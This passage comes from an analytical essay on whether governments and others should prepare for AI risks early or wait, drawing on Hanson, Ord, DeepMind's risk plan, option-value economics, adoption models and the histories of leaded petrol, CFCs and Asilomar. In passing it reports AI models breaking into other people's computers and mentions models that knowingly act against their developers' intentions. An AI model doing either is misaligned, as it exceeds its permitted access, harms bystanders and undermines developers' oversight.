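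He then gives two reasons to put off designing controls. The first is that detailed knowledge of how a system does its job has usually been the key to controlling it, and nobody has that knowledge yet. The second is that if people invest money now instead of spending it on analysis, it will pay for far more analysis later.

How much more money people have by waiting depends on how long they wait. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, money grows by 16% in five years, doubles in about 24 and grows nineteenfold in a century. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI. For anyone who expects large effects within five years, 16% more money would do little to make up for losing five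 years of preparation.

A better reason to postpone analysis is that AI is making it cheaper. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) writes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 when he ran it. Many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed. If he is roughly right, a government that put off a desk study a few years ago could now have it done for much less. But AI does not shorten parliamentary sessions. Furman also writes about the people who learn by doing such work, and a government that stops hiring junior analysts may later be short of experienced ones.

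Hanson told AI Impacts that it is also too early to build a field of experts, much as it would have been too early in the year 1000 to start one on nuclear war. He said a field makes sense only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until somebody needs it. People who want to start early can accept that rule, which restates the lead time argument, but they disagree with Hanson about the dates.

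### Has AI advanced as smoothly as Hanson expected?

Hanson accepts that early work would make sense if progress were "lumpy", meaning it came in a few large jumps. Suppose AI will arrive all at once, on average in 200 years, and nobody will be able to influence it afterwards. Then there is about a half per cent chance that it arrives next year, and he agrees that people should do something. If AI instead comes in many small steps, people will see it approaching.

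Robin Hanson thinks small steps are much more likely, because most innovation consists of them. Even in academic research, the few most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that citations do not measure how surprising a result was. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody knew how close a proof was until he announced one in 2002.

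Since 2022, AI has mostly fitted Hanson's picture of many small steps and several competitors. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others sell capable models, and METR found that the model it tested in June 2026 was roughly on trend. Prices have varied more than Hanson assumed. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI agents doing software work, even at their most economical, cost between 40 cents and $40 for each hour of human work they replaced, though he suspected some of the figures were too high.

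But a smooth advance can still be fast. *AI in 2025*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rising from near-random in April 2023 to over 90% in November 2025. That took 31 months, whereas the US Congress took nine years to decide to set up its Office of Technology Assessment. According to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the world's AI computing capacity is also growing quickly, doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would multiply by about eleven in two years.

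The effects on society have come more slowly. Few companies have seen results from the AI they use, which contradicts Hanson's assumption that abilities would not grow faster than customers could apply them.

Hanson's assumption that owners will quickly notice a misbehaving system also looks weaker. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins into somebody else's computers. Hanson would leave bystanders' losses to liability insurance. But insurers can't price a policy until they have some idea of what courts will hold an AI company responsible for, so legislators, judges and insurers would need to prepare in advance for his remedy to work.

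The LessWrong reply argues that even slow, steady progress can be dangerous. If learning to make powerful AI safe takes five years longer than building it, people could watch the accidents get worse every year without being able to fix the cause. The Collingridge dilemma applies too. According to the reply, people can fairly easily abandon a dangerous kind of AI decades before it works, but not once anyone can download the code. Both points depend on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knows. If a few months with a finished system were enough to solve it, Hanson would be right to wait.

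### Work that pays by being early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asked when an hour of work on risks to humanity's survival does the most good, and concluded that the answer depends on the kind of work.

Research on a specific danger suffers from what Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that the real danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make it easy. He thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

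Other work is worth more when people do it early:

- **Setting direction.** A group that is working on the wrong problem wastes less effort if it finds out sooner.
- **Gaining skills.** Someone who takes a degree at the start of a career has longer to use it, and the same goes for an organisation that learns to run itself well.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people early on might lead to a hundred hours of work by others.

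Ord thought that early work on growth or direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. Another reason he gave to start early was that some research has to happen in stages, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. He was least certain of this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

Ord guessed these factors of ten when there seemed to be plenty of time. The surveys he used gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI. If the date is nearer, specific research loses less value by being done early, because researchers can already see more of what is coming. Recruiting is also less valuable, because new recruits have fewer years to work. Ord allowed for some specific research from the beginning, to check whether a risk was credible and to persuade other academics to take it seriously.

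Ord returned to the subject in March 2026. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to transform the world, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He applies this to someone thinking of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. The book has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value, a modest loss if it was much better than the writer's other options. In a July interview with Wiblin, Ord still thought that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

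Ord's most useful example is the field of AI governance, which studies how governments and other institutions should deal with AI. About ten years before he gave this example, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, and didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Dafoe started before large language models existed, so a field can evidently begin before the design is known. The example is weaker evidence that the field's advice is right. It may also be unrepresentative, because people seldom remember fields that turned out to be unneeded.

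Early work can also depend too much on current politics. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may be leading, and US limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry. A plan that relies on today's officials and firms could be out of date by then, even if its predictions about the technology were right.

### What Google DeepMind leaves for later

A company that builds AI also has to decide which problems to work on before they exist. In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues prefer to "observe and mitigate" most risks. The company releases a product in stages, watches for trouble through monitoring and incident reports, and then adds safety measures to address what has gone wrong.

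Some writers warn that premature rules can do more harm than good, and cite airline deregulation, which brought benefits without making flying less safe. The example is weak because US deregulation removed controls on fares and routes but left the safety rules in place.

Waiting to observe a harm doesn't work when the harm is too severe to let happen even once. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this, so they ruled it out by calculation.

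For severe harms, Shah and colleagues ask whether the abilities behind a risk could plausibly come from improvements researchers can already foresee. If so, the company starts research and develops safeguards. If not, it postpones work on the risk until there is more evidence, which may show the worry was unfounded or suggest a better remedy.

Under this rule, Google DeepMind works now on the misuse of its models by criminals and on models that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. It defers work on goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it learns during use, because current models seemed far from being able to learn that powerfully. It also defers work on systems that edit their own internal settings and on whatever new dangers superintelligence might bring.

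This position is more careful than LeCun's or Hanson's because it requires only a foreseeable path to the dangerous ability, not a finished design. But it is safe only if abilities do not jump suddenly while computing power and research grow steadily. Safety research must also speed up along with everything else, so that researchers still have time to deal with a deferred risk after they see it coming.

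Shah and colleagues take the second condition seriously, since they think AI may soon speed up AI research. They expect it to help safety researchers about as much as AI's builders at first, because both groups run experiments and prepare data, but they say it is hard to predict whether this will last. If AI helps the builders much more, Shah and colleagues would want greater investment in using it for safety. They leave how to do that for later, although their case for deferring some risks depends partly on the answer.

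There are signs that safety research is not keeping pace with AI development. Bengio chairs an international report on AI safety whose first edition appeared in January 2025. By October its writers had issued an update, arguing that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The article also describes progress on reducing the risks as slow. That is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but it gives little support to the assumption that safety research advances as fast as AI.

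Outsiders can't simply copy the rule, either. Google DeepMind can decide late because it prefers safeguards that it can quickly add to the way it already trains models. Legislatures and school systems have few responses they can add that quickly. Shah and colleagues also leave out harms that arise from interactions among many people, firms and AI systems, partly because these often require new norms or institutions. Building those is mostly a job for outsiders and takes a long time.

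### Which preparation depends on the design?

Outsiders can test a proposed step by asking whether they would still be glad to have taken it if the technology turned out to work quite differently. The table applies this test to some preparations for AI.

| Step | What people need to know first |
|---|---|
| Training technical staff for government | The general field, but no particular design |
| Setting up a body to investigate accidents | What sort of accident is serious enough to investigate |
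| Writing liability rules | Who makes, sells and operates the systems |
| Testing for a dangerous ability | What the ability is, but not how a system produces it |
| Keeping criminals away from dangerous models | Whether a few companies control those models |
| Building guardrails into a machine | How the machine chooses what to do |

The first two steps would still be useful after almost any change in design, but the last would not. LeCun's hard-wired objectives, for example, are meant for a different kind of system from today's language models. Keeping criminals away from dangerous models falls in between. Shah and colleagues point out that their approach to misuse assumes that dangerous abilities will come from advanced models built by a few developers. If the abilities came instead from combining several parts that anyone could reproduce, a criminal could rebuild the protected part without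 its safeguards.

A government can often do part of a project now and leave the rest until the design is known. For example, it can hire inspectors and give them the legal right to demand information, then write the inspection manual once there is something to inspect. Inspectors take years to gain experience, while the manual may take months to write.

A step that is useful under many designs may still not be worth its cost. For example, the money spent training inspectors is wasted if the technology never arrives, and their knowledge will be out of date if it arrives decades late. The hardest cases are steps that depend on the design and also take a long time, such as building a factory for one type of protective equipment. Building it early risks making the wrong equipment, but waiting risks having none in time. The choice depends on how likely each mistake is, how bad it would be, and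 the value of waiting to learn more.

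## When does waiting pay?

Economists use "option value" to mean the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied the idea to activities with uncertain environmental costs and concluded that the uncertainty itself can be a reason to restrict them.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes the simplest version of the argument. The owner of a plot of wild land can develop it now, develop it in a second period or leave it wild. Development is permanent. The owner won't learn what the land will be worth in the second period, developed or wild, until that period begins.

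Suppose developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, while wild land will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability. Wild land is worth 9 on average, so an owner who compares averages will develop now. But an owner who waits can build if wild land turns out to be worth 0 and keep it wild if it turns out to be worth 18. That choice is worth 14 on average, which is 4 more than the owner would get by settling the matter today. The option value is therefore 4:

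option value = average of the better use − better of the two averages

Fisher shows that this difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. It can still be too small to justify waiting. If developing early would earn an extra 3 in the first period, waiting is better by 1, but if it would earn an extra 5, the owner should develop now.

Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker can still change course later and will have learned something by then.

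### When acting and waiting are both hard to reverse

Arrow and Fisher meant delaying development when they wrote about waiting, but in arguments about technology, people who want to wait usually mean delaying government action. Option value can support either kind of delay, because both new technologies and new rules can be hard to undo. A company that has published an AI model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. A law may create an agency and a compliance industry and protect established firms from competitors, and all of them will resist its repeal.

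In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) explains that two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy "work in opposite directions". If a government makes power stations install filters and the pollution turns out to be harmless, the money can't be recovered, but if it waits and the pollution turns out to be serious, lakes may stay acid for decades.

Pindyck gives an example in which a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of a pollutant. Each ton does $20 of damage a year, and the pollutant disappears at 2% a year. In ten years, the damage will turn out to be either $10 or $30 a ton, with equal probability. By a standard cost-benefit calculation, adopting the policy now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But the government could wait ten years and adopt it only if the damage is high. In today's money, waiting saves an average of $1.330 billion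 in policy costs and adds $1.243 billion of pollution damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollutant disappears at only 1% a year, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now.

The case for waiting also depends on how far apart the possible outcomes are. It is much stronger if the damage will turn out to be $0 or $40 than if it will be $10 or $30, even though the average is the same. Pindyck explains that a government gains from waiting when the news is good, because it avoids paying for a policy it would have regretted. When the news is bad, it adopts the policy anyway, so making the bad outcome worse doesn't add to the regret. This reasoning assumes the policy would still work in ten years. If a late response would fail, a worse bad outcome is a reason to act sooner.

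Preparation usually closes off fewer choices than restriction does. A government that trains inspectors can't recover their wages, but it can still decide never to regulate, and it gains the option of intervening faster. Option value is therefore a weaker reason to postpone preparation than to postpone a ban. It is still some reason to wait, because preparation that starts before anyone knows what is coming may target the wrong problems.

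### A formula for preparing now or waiting

A simple calculation shows how much the aim matters. It uses five quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the harm will come.
- **B** is the amount of harm that well-aimed preparation averts.
- **C** is the cost of preparing.
- **e** is the share of B that outsiders avert if they prepare blind, before they know what form the harm will take.
- **q** is the probability of adequate warning if the harm is coming.

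Outsiders who prepare now spend C whether or not the harm comes. If it does, they avert eB, so preparing now is worth peB − C on average.

Outsiders who wait spend nothing unless a warning comes. If it does, they spend C on well-aimed preparation and prevent B in harm. If the harm comes without adequate warning, they prevent none of it. Waiting is therefore worth pq(B − C).

Preparing now is better when peB − C is greater than pq(B − C). Putting the costs on one side and the benefits on the other gives:

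C(1 − pq) < pB(e − q)

The left side is the extra amount outsiders expect to spend by preparing now, and the right side is the extra harm they expect to avert.

Suppose the harm has a 20% chance of occurring, well-aimed preparation averts 60 units of it and costs 5 units, and there is a 50% chance of adequate warning. The table compares the case where blind preparation is 90% as effective as well-aimed preparation with the case where it is 70% as effective.

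| | e = 0.9 | e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of preparing now | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Extra harm averted by preparing now | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Value of preparing now | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Value of waiting | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Outsiders should prepare now in the first case and wait in the second. With these numbers, preparing now makes sense only if blind preparation is at least 87.5% as good as well-aimed preparation.

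The left side of the formula is always positive, so preparing now can be better than waiting only if e is greater than q. That is, the share of the harm that blind preparation averts must be larger than the chance of a timely warning. Higher stakes make the cost matter less, but they don't remove this condition. If e is 0.4 and q is 0.5, waiting is better no matter how large the harm is.

Several disputes in earlier sections are about e and q. People who doubt that anyone can foresee a technology's effects, or who want to see a design first, think e is low. People who stress how long laws and institutions take to build think q is low. Robin Hanson expects smooth progress, which is a reason to think q is high.

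The formula leaves out several things. A late response may still do some good, which favours waiting. If outsiders without adequate warning could avert even a fifth of the harm, waiting would be worth 6.2 and would be the better choice in both columns. Preparation can also have side effects, such as a stockpile that helps in another emergency or a new agency that looks for things to regulate. Outsiders may respond to false alarms, incurring C without averting any harm. Real decisions have more than two dates, so a government that waits this year can reconsider next year, knowing a bit more but with less time left.

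The most important omission is that outsiders can often take a crude step now and still prepare properly if a warning comes. The crude step then matters only if the harm comes without warning, which has a 10% chance in the example. Suppose the step costs 1 unit and averts 30% of the harm, or 18 units. It saves 1.8 units on average, so it is worth taking even though its e of 0.3 is well below the q of 0.5. The rule that e must exceed q therefore applies only to a single programme that outsiders can carry out either now or later. Cheap first steps can be worth taking at a much lower e, and when the stakes are very high, even a poorly aimed one can be worthwhile.

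### Will there be a fire alarm?

For AI, estimates of q vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2017 that people should not expect a usable warning before artificial general intelligence (AGI). He compared this to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted 10% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three students, nobody reacted.

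Yudkowsky thinks the students saw the smoke but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because whatever a new system could do, somebody respectable would be able to explain why it didn't count.

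Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a word such as "it" refers to.

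Examples like these show that experts can fail to foresee developments, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky picked them because the experts were wrong, and people rarely retell stories about scientists who correctly predicted that something would take fifty years.

In early 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, took the opposite view. He wrote that certain achievements would serve as canaries in a coal mine, and that when one of the canaries collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He named four:

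- An AI system works out for itself what it needs to learn and how to learn it.
- Cars drive themselves as well as people do.
- An AI doctor handles a wide range of a human doctor's tasks, such as interviewing patients and considering complications.
- A voice assistant such as Alexa holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

*Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about…”*, a forum post that reprints the article with comments, agrees that these would be signs but objects that they would come too late. A machine that could do everything a doctor does would already be close to human-level AI, leaving little time for work that may take many years. The post compares Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund a public health agency until a local outbreak has begun.

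Yudkowsky and Etzioni are partly talking about different things. A warning is adequate only if a sign comes early enough and people recognise it. If there is an 80% chance of an early sign and a 50% chance that people recognise it, q is only 40%. Etzioni's argument is mostly about whether a sign will come early enough, and the smoke experiment is about whether people will recognise it.

### What has happened to the canaries?

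AI has clearly met Etzioni's warning sign for conversation. When he told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what he should do, Alexa couldn't answer. Chatbots have handled questions like this easily since about 2023, and they can discuss most subjects at length.

The other three are harder to judge. Driverless taxis exist, but Etzioni asked for human-level driving, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a car that drives only in certain cities meets that standard. Chatbots can do much of the interviewing and reasoning that he expected of an AI doctor, but doctors do more than that. As for machines that set their own learning problems, even METR could not be sure whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automating research.

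This record gives some support to both men. Etzioni was right that at least one sign would be easy to recognise, and human-level AI did not follow it immediately. More than three years have passed since then, longer than his critic seemed to expect. Whether that is ample time to prepare depends on how long the preparations take.

Yudkowsky was right that people would disagree about the early signs of AGI. When chatbots became fluent, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun drew opposite conclusions from them. But his prediction that only a working AGI would let people act without fear of looking foolish now seems too strong. Many respected people have since signed calls for preparation, a pause or a slowdown. Worrying about AI gradually became respectable as the signs accumulated, without any single event that settled the matter. It is less clear that this led to much preparation, since people can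 sign a letter without doing any of the work it calls for.

One remedy is to agree on the warning signs in advance, so that they are harder to explain away later. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a method for identifying early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. Monitoring can also raise q, but only if the people watching know which signs matter.

### Learning by waiting

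Waiting also helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Recent economic models of AI differ on how fast society should adopt it, largely because they are based on different assumptions about how that learning happens.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn as time passes, however much they use the technology. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

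Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology will ever cause a disaster and, if it will, the disaster strikes at a rate of about 10% a year. After ten years without one, the chance that it ever will falls to about 8%. Society should therefore begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and let the others follow as confidence grows. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output today outweighs the expected loss from being unable to abandon it after a disaster. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

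A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster, so faster progress increases the potential damage. Faster progress also puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. The result holds when the potential damage is large. It may not hold at first, because a technology that improves quickly also becomes worth using sooner.

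In this model, private firms will adopt the technology too fast if they don't bear all of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government can't set such taxes, it can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

The assumption about learning is plausible for some dangers. For example, researchers can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon without releasing it to the public. The assumption is less plausible for one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, in which secondary schools adopt chatbots and can't give them up after they turn out to harm pupils' learning. Nobody could discover that harm unless some pupils used the chatbots, though a trial in a few schools might be enough.

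### Learning by using

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He supposes that harms appear only when people use AI, and that wider use makes them more likely to appear. He calls the rival assumption "lab learning".

Suppose AI brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage worth 3 in each. A government thinks there is a 35% chance that it is harmful. Considering the first period alone, the government expects a loss of 0.05 and should not allow AI. But if everyone uses AI in the first period, the government learns whether it is harmful and can withdraw it if so. There is a 65% chance that AI is harmless and can be used for a second period. Even if the government values the second period at only 90% of the first, that chance is worth 0.585,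 far more than the expected loss of 0.05. The government should therefore let everyone use AI immediately.

In Gans's model too, it is better to go slower if the government can't withdraw AI later. With the same numbers, the best choice is to allow a little under half of the possible use in the first period. Some use is still better than none because people learn from it, and this amount gives a fair chance of discovering any harm without committing everyone to a technology that may turn out badly.

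Gans also points out that regulation can discourage innovation before anyone knows whether the regulation is needed. He cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their legal liability.

Gans's argument depends on harms appearing soon after adoption. Doctors were using X-rays widely long before the cancers appeared, and faster adoption would have exposed more patients without making the cancers develop sooner. His argument also depends on somebody noticing the harm and being able to act on it. Gans accepts this, and discusses combining fast adoption with policies that limit harms once they emerge. His model is therefore a poor argument against preparation. A government that wants to learn from widespread use needs people to collect the evidence and a workable way to withdraw a product.

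A small trial may teach enough at much lower risk. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Gaurav Tewari, who works at an investment firm, studies a company that can install an AI system throughout its business, run a limited pilot or wait. He finds that a pilot is better than waiting when the skills staff gain from it are worth more than it costs. Like Acemoglu and Lensman, he finds that faster progress can justify delaying full adoption, but his reason is different. A system installed today may be hard to upgrade, so the company could miss most of the later improvement. A pilot lets staff learn how to use AI without tying the company to one version. Schools and hospitals could also run pilots, although a pilot in one school can't show what happens when every pupil in the country has a chatbot.

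### Speed limits

People learn about most technologies both by using them and by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) account for both kinds of learning, and for side effects that appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough, as happened with X-rays.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that decides how fast to expand a technology and can't shrink it later. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also gain more than society does if the technology goes well, or suffer less if it goes badly. The regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that works best in the worst case.

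They propose a limit on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator raises or lowers as it learns more. If a company that is keener on expansion than society chooses to grow more slowly than the limit allows, it probably has a good reason, such as bad news that only it knows, and society would want it to slow down too. When the company wants to grow faster, its enthusiasm is much weaker evidence that society would benefit, because other people would bear part of the harm. A limit therefore lets the company act on its own knowledge to slow down, but not to grow faster than the regulator allows. Among rules that work this well, it is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

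This result depends on the expansion being irreversible. If the company could undo it at no cost, it could expand now, learn from what happened and retreat if necessary.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why a period without disaster can mislead. Acemoglu and Lensman, and also Gans, correctly treat such a period as good news, but some harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or a market crash. Each year without one can make a company just hopeful enough to continue, even when society, with the same evidence, would prefer it to stop. A strict limit protects against this, but an ordinary tax on development may not.

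All of these models mainly concern how fast to use or develop a technology, so they bear more directly on restriction than on preparation. But the 2026 paper includes an extension in which people can make a harmful technology safer over time, for example by writing new laws or developing a vaccine, and this becomes harder as the technology grows. Slower growth then gives people time to prepare as well as to learn, but they still have to do the preparation.

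Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how strict a limit on AI should be, or who should set it. They think the 2023 letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins and OpenAI slowed its work. The known damage was limited, so these events don't prove that the letter was right. But a risk can be worth guarding against even if it never comes to pass, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the letter was wrong.

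## What happened when outsiders acted early, and when they waited?

Economic models can show when early action would be worthwhile, but only history can show how often early warnings were right. The cases below are ones that each side likes to cite, so they are far from a random sample.

### Leaded petrol

Scientists predicted the problems with lead in petrol almost as soon as somebody proposed adding it, although David Collingridge wrote that nobody could have predicted them in 1908. In 1922 Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. That October, William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", as the historians Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?*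 (1985). He expected lead dust to hang in the air along busy streets.

One official wanted to run experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General asked the chemical company DuPont about the health effects, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

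GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. GM and its partners had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and the contract eventually gave Ethyl the right to approve the results before publication. In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a processing plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and 35 became severely ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released findings that cleared the fuel.

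At a conference in May 1925, a representative of Ethyl called the company's lead additive for petrol an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted its makers to prove it harmless before selling it. He had warned in April that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation", according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. Most public health experts at the conference thought it unfair to ban the fuel without definite proof of harm.

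Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists examined 252 drivers, garage staff and other workers. Seven months later the committee reported no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer and wider use might cause chronic diseases that such a short study could not detect. It urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue the research. That research never took place, and Ethyl and scientists it employed did the later studies.

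Much as Joshua Gans recommends for AI, the committee planned to let people use the fuel, watch for harm and withdraw it if necessary. The plan failed because the government left the monitoring to the company with the most to lose if harm was found. The leading public health journal had also published an unsigned editorial reporting the fuel's "complete safety". *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us* (Rosner, 2026) explains that an undisclosed consultant to the industry wrote the editorial.

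The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limits on lead in petrol on health grounds in 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the agency decided it did not need irrefutable evidence of harm, and had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

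*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 per person. The total includes the effects of lead from every source, though petrol was the main one from the 1940s to the late 1980s. Nobody measured children's blood lead nationally before 1976, so the earlier figures are inferred from leaded petrol sales.

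Outsiders were right about leaded petrol, and this didn't take remarkable foresight, since they knew that lead was poisonous and that cars would spread it. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative, so a ban might also have cost less than the industry suggested.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers later used in refrigerators and spray cans. Even independent scientists saw no danger in them at first. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported that nearly all the CFCs ever made of the two main types were still in the atmosphere, and wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard" (*(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*). A year later the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and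 releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told Congress that Rowland's warning about CFCs and the ozone layer was "purely speculative", Multinational Monitor (1990) reported. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, the company asked for more facts "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence". That year it also promised to stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company. Organizers of professional meetings sometimes invited Rowland to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation, the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reported.

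The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, before anyone had observed the ozone loss that Molina and Rowland predicted. According to DuPont, the ban and similar steps elsewhere kept world production below its 1974 peak through 1983. Public interest then faded, and in 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce ozone by only 5 to 7%.

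In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* explains why the hole shocked scientists, who had predicted that reactions between gases would destroy ozone higher in the stratosphere. The hole came from reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that no forecast had included. Governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention that March, which set up a framework for sharing research and negotiating controls but required no cuts in CFCs. In 1987 governments used that framework to agree the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century.

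In March 1988, after NASA reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs and called the treaty's 50% cut inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). By then CFCs were becoming less profitable and the company had promising substitutes to sell.

Molina and Rowland were right about the cause but wrong about where the worst damage would appear. Their warning was still useful because the remedy, making less of the gas, was the same either way. Governments had also started negotiating before the crisis, so they did not have to begin with nothing in 1985. A slide presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) quotes a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

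The success was partly luck. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought that the end of the problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Anyone waiting to observe the harm would have had to wait for good enough instruments. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* calculates that modern satellites could have detected human damage to ozone by the late 1950s, mostly from an older solvent, carbon tetrachloride.

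### Asilomar

The first public warning about genetic engineering came from scientists in the field. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, or perhaps cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the research should continue.

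They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence of safety built up.

The response was quick because the people who raised the alarm could stop their own experiments, and one agency paid for much of the research. These experiments have caused no known epidemic. The precautions may have helped, but the danger may also have been small from the start, as several of the scientists later concluded.

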